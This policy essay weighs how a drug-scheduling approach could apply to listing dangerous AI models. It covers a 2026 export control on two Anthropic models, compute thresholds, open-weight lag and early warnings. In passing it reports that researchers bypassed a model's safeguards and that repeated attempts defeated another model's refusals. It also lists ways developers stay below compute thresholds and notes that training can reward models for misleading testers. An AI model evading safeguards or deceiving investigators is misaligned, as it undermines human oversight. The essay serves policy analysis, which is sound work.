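A drug listing names a molecule, so a laboratory can check whether the law covers a powder that police have seized. A list of dangerous AI could name a particular model, a class of models defined by the amount of computation used to train them, a capability, or a developer. Premise 5 of the argument for copying the drug system is that listing something changes what people do. Whether that is true depends largely on which of the four a government lists.

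| What the list names | Evidence for listing it | What can follow legally | How to escape it | How it becomes outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Tests of that model, or reports about it | A licence requirement, as for two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Release a slightly different model, or use a rival's | A new version replaces the model |
| A class defined by training computation | The developer's own figures | Safety duties, as in the EU | Get the same abilities with less training | Training becomes more efficient |
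| A capability | A test result under recorded conditions | Duties for every model that reaches a set level | Test half-heartedly, or choose conditions that give a low score | Models outgrow the test |
| A developer | Its conduct, ownership or location | Loss of government contracts or of access to technology | Work through another company | The company changes, or others catch up |

The United States tried the first of these in an emergency.

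### Fable and Mythos, 9 to 30 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before release.

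The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This applied even to its own foreign employees in the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos.

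Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

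Both grounds were doubtful, because people who use a model over the internet never receive a copy of it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence, that a foreign laboratory could extract Fable's abilities by training its own model on Fable's answers. But under export law, releasing a finished program doesn't count as releasing its source code merely because someone might reconstruct the code from it.

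Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the government's stated reason for the export control was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Lutnick's letter did not explain what those users might do with them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that Fable could work as a cyber weapon, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the company had refused, so the government imposed the export control as a last resort.

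Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the process. It said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. No developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over narrow failures would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

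Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government published nothing to contradict them. They are strong evidence that the reported flaws alone did not justify a recall. They don't rule out that one failure was a sign of others. That possibility would have been a better reason to act quickly, because only the safeguards kept Fable's users from the hacking abilities of Mythos.

Opposition to the control grew quickly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what would get the control lifted (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued.

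Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. The letter allowed about 100 organisations named in an annex, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. The controls on Fable stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the annex at any time. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

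Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department acted. Lutnick withdrew the control on 30 June, and public access to Fable resumed the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious failures of its safeguards, and provide computing power for government research.

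The order changed what companies did. Anthropic built a new safeguard in just over two weeks. OpenAI, which was not subject to the order, agreed to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing process (S&P Global, 2026). But the order took effect within hours only because both models ran on computers under Anthropic's control. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have recalled copies that others had already downloaded.

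### How emergency drug control compares

Drug law has emergency procedures too. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) explains that since 2011 the UK has been able to place a new drug under a temporary order while experts study its harms. The order lasts up to a year. The US Controlled Substances Act provides a similar power for drugs that pose an imminent hazard to public safety, which makes it the closest comparison with Lutnick's letter.

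| | US emergency control of a drug | Export control on Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The government publishes its intention and its grounds 30 days ahead | A private letter with about 90 minutes to comply |
| Evidence | Officials must consider the pattern and extent of abuse and the risk to public health, and the health department can comment | Lutnick cited a risk of diversion but published no assessment, and no other department had to agree |
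| Appeal | Courts can't review the order directly, but a defendant can challenge it at trial | Anthropic negotiated, and a customer sued |
| Removal | The order expires after two years, or three with an extension, unless a permanent listing replaces it | The control applied "until further notice", and Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days |

The drug procedure gives limited protection to the people it affects, since they can't go to court until someone faces prosecution. Its 30 days of notice would also be too long for a model that could help an attacker right away. But the other protections would have taken the Commerce Department very little time, since Lutnick could have included reasons, an expiry date and conditions for removal in the same letter.

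Anthropic got its models back much sooner than a drug maker could expect to, largely because a model, unlike a molecule, can be retrained. An emergency listing of a model can therefore work as a demand for repairs if the government says what needs to be fixed.

### Replacement after a drug ban

Most new drugs in Britain come from abroad, and China has long been a major source. In May 2019 China banned fentanyl and chemically related drugs as a class. Customs seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China fell from over 116 kilograms in 2017 to under 200 grams in 2019, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*.

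Rock and colleagues examined what happened to the drugs that laboratories found in people who had died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Adding up their figures by chemical family gives this picture:

| Detections in deaths | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fentanyl analogues | 82 | 17 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| New nitazenes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 13 |

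Nitazenes, the family that includes isotonitazene, have a different core structure from fentanyl, so China's 2019 definition did not cover them. They arrived as the fentanyl family disappeared. The same thing happened on a smaller scale among the nitazenes. China controlled isotonitazene in 2021, and detections fell from 17 that year to 2 the next, while those of a close relative, N-pyrrolidino etonitazene, rose from 4 to 8.

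Most of the fall in fentanyl analogues came before the class ban, so the ban can't explain all of it. Carfentanil, which China had controlled separately in 2017, made up 51 of that year's 82 detections and then disappeared from the figures. The numbers are also small, laboratories don't screen every body for every drug, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. Still, the order of events fits the wider pattern. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* also associates the class bans in China and the United States with the rise of opioids outside the fentanyl family.

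China banned the nitazenes as a class in July 2025. By 10 March 2026 EUDA was warning member states about another opioid family, the orphines, and it thought the Chinese ban might be part of the reason (EUDA's *Initial report on spirochlorphine* (2026)). The two opioids that the EU listed in December are orphines. One orphine had reached Europe by about 2019, according to the Colombo Plan's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026), so producers already had an alternative when China banned the nitazenes. The alternative was no safer, since UNODC, the UN's drugs office, cites laboratory studies in which the orphine cychlorphine was more potent than fentanyl.

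A class ban can still achieve a lot. In May 2021 China banned many families of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis. Detections of synthetic cannabinoids in UK deaths fell from 112 that year to 14 in 2022, and only three of the 14 involved compounds known to be outside the Chinese definition. Replacements came from a different group of drugs. *Investigation of the In Vitro and In Vivo Metabolism* notes that semi-synthetic cannabinoids, which chemists make by modifying substances from the cannabis plant, emerged in 2022.

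The UK controlled most of the drugs in the study before China did, with little visible effect on deaths. Rock and colleagues conclude that bans work best in the country that makes the product. By the same reasoning, a British listing of an American AI model could restrict its use in Britain but would have much less influence over its development. The same would be true of an American listing of a Chinese model.

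Replacement could also be faster with AI. A drug producer has to find another compound, make it and ship it, but someone who loses access to one model can open an account with another company the same afternoon. If Anthropic's tests were right, a hacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have found the same flaws with several models that remained available and were not covered by the listing, which named only two.

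### Generic definitions and computing thresholds

A generic definition covers a whole family of drugs by their shared features, including drugs that nobody has made yet. The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations similarly applies to any AI model above that level, whoever develops it. With either approach, lawmakers don't have to write a new law for every variant.

But the boundary of a drug family is harder to cross. Chemists often define a family by the core structure its members share, and altering that core may ruin the drug's effect. By contrast, an AI developer who reaches the same ability with less computation saves money, and companies would look for such savings even if no law mentioned computing power.

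Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. If the rate of improvement is g, then:

computation needed after t years = computation needed now / g^t

An ability that needs 10^25 operations today would need a tenth as many in about 25 months at the slow end of that range, and in less than seven months at the fast end. A fixed threshold would miss new models as dangerous as those it was meant to catch. Lowering the threshold every year would help, but it would also cover smaller developers and many harmless models.

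Developers can also stay below the line deliberately. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), identify four ways to do so:

- They can fine-tune a smaller model, meaning train it further for a particular purpose.
- They can reuse parts of existing models.
- They can expand a model that someone has already trained.
- They can let the model use more computation when it answers, instead of during training.

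Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Suppose a company takes an open-weight model that needed 9 × 10^24 operations to train and uses another 1 per cent of that computation to specialise it in hacking. The model may now be far more dangerous, but the total is 9.09 × 10^24 operations, so it would stay below the EU's threshold even if the rule counted every operation in the model's history.

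The fourth method is even harder to regulate. *Beyond Training* uses illustrative figures in which a model trained with 10^24 operations matches one trained with 10^26 by reasoning for longer or making repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that extra reasoning can make a large difference. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* reviews imposes a duty based on computation used after training.

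Pistillo and Villalobos still defend thresholds, mainly because regulators can use them to identify potentially dangerous models in advance. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, not as the sole basis for choosing safeguards. That seems right, since the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do.

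A closer equivalent of a generic definition would cover a listed model and any model derived from it, whether by further training or by training another model on its answers. This would cover the modified hacking model if the original were listed, but not an independently developed model with the same ability. Outsiders may also find it hard to prove where a model came from.

### Naming an ability or a company

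Listing a capability would also cover models that rivals developed independently. If the law applied to any model that could break into a well-defended company network without human help, switching to another developer's model would not get around it. The four House members were asking for something like this when they asked whether the Commerce Department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

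US export law already provides a way to make such a rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that the main control list doesn't yet cover. Items normally stay there for a year unless the department extends the classification or moves them to the main list. Developers would know the criteria in advance, and officials would have to revisit them. Measuring capabilities would be difficult because developers have little reason to draw out a product's best performance if a high score would lead to restrictions.

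Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting criteria for a related problem, how to judge the severity of a failure in a model's safeguards. Anthropic's proposal would score each failure on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools allow?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people learn the method?

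These questions resemble the five criteria that the EU drugs agency uses at its review meetings, and they would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first question. But companies shouldn't be the only ones to set the scale, because they pay for a recall while other people suffer most of the harm from a missed danger.

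Listing a developer avoids having to test each model, but the list can then lose its connection to any particular danger. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow military use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the designation and a related order to end all government use of Anthropic's products, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government appealed. The dispute was about the company's terms of use, but the designation affected its harmless models as much as its most powerful ones. The designation also made the June order look worse, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reported speculation that the government was singling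 the company out.

A government can also list developers by location. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. A company could try to get around this through a foreign subsidiary, so data centres must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule may slow the development of dangerous models, but it applies to a Chinese company whether it is training a medical model or a hacking model. The same document formally repealed a Biden-era rule, never enforced, that would have put some model weights on the export control list.

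### Duties without a ban

The EU mostly lists drugs that have hardly any lawful use, so a ban affects few legitimate users. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses. The people who lost Fable in June were using it for ordinary programming and for defending computer systems, and presumably very few were planning an attack. One might object that any list of dangerous models would deprive many people of something useful to stop a few from misusing it.

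Even in drug law, a listing isn't always a ban. Morphine is under international control, and hospitals use it every day. The law requires licences, records and secure storage, and punishes supply outside that system. The EU's systemic-risk class likewise places duties on the developer but leaves the model on sale. Lutnick's second letter applied the same idea more crudely, letting about 100 organisations use Mythos while everyone else waited.

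Duties can become a ban if nobody can comply with them. The June order formally required only a licence for foreign users, but it shut out Americans because Anthropic couldn't tell who was foreign. Fable's new filter also made the model less useful to programmers who had done nothing wrong. A government that lists a model should check what the developer can do before setting a deadline.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because their developers can't monitor users or add filters to copies that other people run, though they can test the models before release and publish what they find. If a listing required monitoring or filters, no developer could lawfully publish the weights of a listed model. Governments might decide that some capabilities justify such a rule, but they should defend it as a ban on releasing open-weight models, because that would be its effect.

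## How long a warning lasts before a capability spreads

Premise 6 of the argument for copying the drug system is that detection, assessment and action all finish before the harm spreads. A subtraction shows how much time is left over:

useful warning time = S − (D + A + R)

S is the time from a hazard's first appearance until it is widely available. D, A and R are the times people take to detect it, assess it and respond. If subtracting D, A and R from S leaves two months, the response was complete two months before the hazard became widespread. A negative result means the response came too late.

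### Isotonitazene: too late for a ban, early enough for an alert

Counting from the first known seizure in April 2019, the formal notification of isotonitazene took about five months, the assessment another nine, and the ban a further twelve until the deadline for national law. No official date marks when the drug became widely available. However, UNODC noted that six European countries had reported it by 28 March 2020, about twelve months after that first seizure. If that counts as wide availability, the results are:

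ban: 12 − (5 + 9 + 12) = −14 months

alert: 12 − (5 + 0 + 1) = 6 months

The alert needs no formal assessment, and the calculation assumes that laboratories and hospitals take a month to respond to it.

Six countries may be too low a threshold for calling the drug widespread. In September 2020 the European Commission still counted only five member states with the drug, according to a press text in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Fight against drugs* (the sixth country, the UK, had left the EU). The threshold may also be too high, because an online seller could send the drug anywhere from the first day. But the alert was early if the drug became widespread any time after October 2019, and the ban was late if it did so any time before June 2021, so even a large error in S would not change the conclusion.

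### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A dangerous AI ability is widely available once an open-weight model has it, because anyone can then use it without the developer's permission or safeguards. If the ability first appears in a closed model, which stays on its developer's servers, S is roughly the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models. Researchers estimate this lag by matching a new open-weight model to an older closed model that performs similarly, then counting the months between their release dates.

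AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared open-weight and frontier models on hacking. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, based on GLM-5.3.

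| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show whether the lag is now growing or shrinking, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers of open-weight models may have trained on the public questions, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

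Six months is a reasonable working figure for the lag before hacking capabilities spread. The table shows, in months, the useful warning time for a new closed model and how it would change if the lag halved.

| Response | Time needed | Six-month lag | Three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban as slow as the one on isotonitazene | 26 | −20 | −23 |
| A listing as fast as cychlorphine's, counting only from the review meeting to the Commission's act | 8 | −2 | −5 |
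| An alert followed by repairs | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| The same alert and repairs, starting two months before the model's release | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The alert and repair times are invented: two weeks to detect the capability, two weeks to assess it and three months to fix the most important software.

Halving the lag before a capability spreads shortens the warning time by three months in every case. A ban would be too late either way, but an alert that would have come in time would now be late. Two months' notice before release would be enough to make the alert timely again. A government that wants more warning time would therefore gain more from early access to unreleased models than from a faster committee.

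Defenders could become less safe even if the lag stayed the same. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025, so defenders may now have more new abilities to prepare for in each six-month window. If someone stole a closed model's weights and published them, the window would end immediately.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

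Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had a nine-week head start in securing their software. It ran from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 to the general release of Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. Fable's safeguards preserved some of the partners' advantage. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months, it would have run out between early October and early November. AISI cautioned that its estimate was not a prediction of how soon open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

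Defenders didn't get the full benefit of this time because Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement prohibited some sharing of information about software vulnerabilities, even with trusted organisations. Rep. Gottheimer asked the company to drop those terms and later praised it for acting, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. Such terms can keep a flaw secret from attackers, but they also delay the warning to other organisations that use the same software.

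The export control in June lost defenders more time. In their open letter, the security experts complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Fable was unavailable for 18 days, about a tenth of a six-month window. A ban imposed during the warning period can use up time that defenders need, unless it exempts them from the start. The Commerce Department's second letter exempted some of them, but only after two weeks.

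By late August, more than four months after the April announcement, a lot of software still needed repair. OpenAI, Anthropic and over 100 other organisations published a letter asking businesses and governments to treat cyber defence as "an immediate leadership priority" and fix existing weaknesses in their software, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The three months that the table allows for repairs may therefore be optimistic, especially for organisations that weren't among Anthropic's partners.

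### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The second case concerns a weakness that an ordinary software patch can't fix. Public-key cryptography lets two computers set up a private connection without first sharing a secret. It relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for attackers to solve. Post-quantum cryptography, which is gradually replacing the older methods, relies on different problems that experts believe even a quantum computer couldn't solve.

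Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The newer US post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses.

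The US government had issued its own warning three days earlier, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, the NSA said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

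This is close to what O'Brien and co-authors proposed in 2024. The finders told the government privately, the government passed the warning to an ally, and defenders heard about it before any known attack. No ban was involved, and banning the models would not have removed the weaknesses, which are in the mathematics.

Outsiders can't calculate D and A for this case, because the companies haven't published the dates of discovery. They can compare the plans for R:

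| Who has to switch | Target | Time from the joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| The highest-priority systems in the UK | End of 2030 | About 4 years |
| US federal agencies | 2030 | Up to about 4 years |

The companies will be safe if attackers need more than seven months to find and use the weaknesses. The slower organisations may need the secret to last about four years. Yet the NCSC has not revised its timetable. Whitehouse did stress, however, that the deadlines "aren't optional". An executive order brought the American deadline forward from 2035 earlier this year, before the announcement.

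The lag of open-weight models is only a rough guide to how long the secret will last. Researchers measured it on hacking tests and released models, whereas these discoveries came from mathematical work by unreleased ones. A mathematical method can also spread as a few pages of text, without any model at all. On the other hand, two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third laboratory with similar models could do the same. (The companies haven't said whether they found the same ones.)

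Defenders were lucky that years of preparation for quantum computers had already produced a replacement, which shortened the response to an unexpected discovery by AI. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

For some information, though, the warning came too late. As the NSA pointed out, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to decrypt later. Better encryption can't protect those copies, so the secrets in them are safe only if they stop mattering before the attack on the weaker encryption becomes practical.

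### Once the weights are public

The comparison with a street drug market fits open-weight models better than closed ones. The original developer may be well known, but other people can modify the model, rename it and pass it on, and nobody is responsible for all the copies. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no inspector could verify that everyone had deleted them.

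Developers can't add filters to those copies, and the safeguards inside an open-weight model may also be weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, so a less reliable model might still succeed eventually.

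Some of the loudest warnings about open-weight models come from their competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both companies have been alerting policymakers to the risks and stand to benefit if governments scrutinise these models more closely. The warnings may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to rely on measurements from AISI and Epoch AI instead. AISI also lists benefits of open-weight models, including privacy, lower cost and safety research that needs access to the weights.

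### Monitoring the market in agent tools

Tools can give an existing model new abilities, so they need monitoring too. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* describes the nearest AI counterpart to monitoring a drug market. In a project with the Bank of England, AISI tracked public collections of tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to other software. It counted 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026.

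| What AISI measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools, over about a year | About 5,000 | 177,000 |
| Downloads, over about a year | 80,000 | 14 million |
| Share of monthly downloads that were tools for taking action, over 16 months | 24% | 65% |
| Servers with tools for making payments, January 2025 to January 2026 | 46 | Over 1,200 |
| Share of new servers built with detectable AI help, January 2025 to January 2026 | 6% | 55% |

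The most useful signal is the change in the type of tool people download. Early on, they mostly downloaded tools that let an agent read files or look things up, but by late 2025 they mostly downloaded tools that let it take actions, often on the open web, where there are few controls. Payment tools increased about 26-fold, and many were for cryptocurrency, where a mistaken or fraudulent transfer may be irreversible. None of this required a new model, so a system that counted only model releases would have missed it.

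The study covers public tools but not those that companies or criminals build privately. Its regional figures rely on a download service with mostly Western users, so they may understate activity elsewhere. Downloads don't show whether anyone used a tool, or what for, and 90 per cent of them were of tools for software development and other IT work. Drug agencies deal with similar gaps by making test purchases. An AI institute could similarly connect the most popular new tools to a leading open-weight model and test what the combination can do.

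Incident reporting also needs a wider set of reporters. In their October 2026 memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act does not equip the state to monitor agents or open-weight models. The Act defines frontier models by training cost and computing power, and it places its duties on their developers, who can't see most incidents involving downloaded copies. They therefore recommend reporting throughout the deployment chain, and criteria based on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

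That would bring AI reporting closer to the drug network, which doesn't depend on producers. The AI equivalents of its police, hospitals and laboratories might be the platforms that host models, the cloud companies that run them, the businesses that deploy agents and the people those agents harm. But a small business is less able than OpenAI to write a good report. Matias and Zhang want standards for writing and analyzing reports, and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading the people who test or investigate them, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this.

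Even a good report may not identify the model. A hospital can send a blood sample to a laboratory to find out which opioid a patient took, but the victim of a cyberattack may have only traces in its logs. Investigators may never learn which model the attacker used unless they seize the attacker's computer and find the model's file on it.

### What governments can still do after a release

Recalling an open-weight model is unrealistic, but an AI institute can test it as soon as it appears and tell defenders what it can do. Testing should be quicker than assessing a new drug, because a closed model will often have shown the same ability some months earlier and the tests will already exist. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 as soon as its weights were public.

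Platforms can stop distributing a dangerous version of a model, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. These measures would make the model harder for casual users to find and run, though they would not stop a capable criminal with a private copy. Banks and payment companies can add checks on automated transfers, which would work whichever model an AI agent used.

Defenders can use the model too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, and Cisco has released open-weight models that search for flaws in code. A critic quoted in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. Both points seem right. Open-weight models help organisations with skilled security staff, so public money would do the most good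 at those without such staff.

Governments have their best opportunity to act before the next release. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but not open-weight ones. This is backwards if the aim is to catch irreversible mistakes. A developer can fix or withdraw a closed model after a bad test result, but testing an open-weight model is most valuable while the developer can still decide not to publish it.

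### Does a public warning help attackers?

One objection to early warning is that it advertises the hazard. An alert about an unusually strong opioid might attract some buyers, and attackers who hear that a model can break encryption learn that looking for that capability is worth their time.

The cryptography warning shows how much people can infer from very little. Within hours of the NSA's advisory, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had compared the algorithms the agency told operators to look for with those it still allowed. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common method, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already favoured the same alternatives. Attackers could read the same advisory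 and make the same guess as Valsorda, whether or not he is right.

Vague warnings also make things harder for defenders, because an organisation that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide what to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes the public and most security experts trying to work out what was wrong from scraps of information. Soghoian worries that this will lead to a panicked switch to new cryptography, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

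Attackers can sometimes learn about a flaw from its fix, without having to discover it themselves. Software projects such as Firefox publish their source code, so a security fix may be visible before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The remedy is to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, since hiding the flaw for good would leave every user exposed.

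Whether to publish depends on who gains more time. If a warning would let attackers act x months sooner and let defenders finish y months sooner, then:

change in useful warning time = y − x

If the cryptography announcement helps attackers find the weakness three months earlier but persuades a bank to finish its migration a year earlier, the bank gains nine months. But if a company's unreleased model has found a flaw in one brand of water pump that only the manufacturer can fix, a public warning would help attackers and do little for anyone else. The company should then tell the manufacturer first and the public once a fix is ready.

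Sellers often learn little from a drug warning because they already know what they have. Isotonitazene, for example, was on sale online before the EMCDDA notified its network. The EMCDDA's public risk assessment described the drug's manufacture as straightforward, but the methods were already in the scientific literature. An alert can also concentrate on symptoms and treatment, which are more useful to doctors than to dealers.

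With AI, x can be much larger, because the developer may be the only one who knows the ability exists. This supports warning defenders privately at first, but not keeping the secret indefinitely. Rivals may discover the same ability, and an open-weight model may have it within months. Each private warning should therefore come with a date for reviewing whether to make it public, early enough for people outside the first group to act before the ability spreads.
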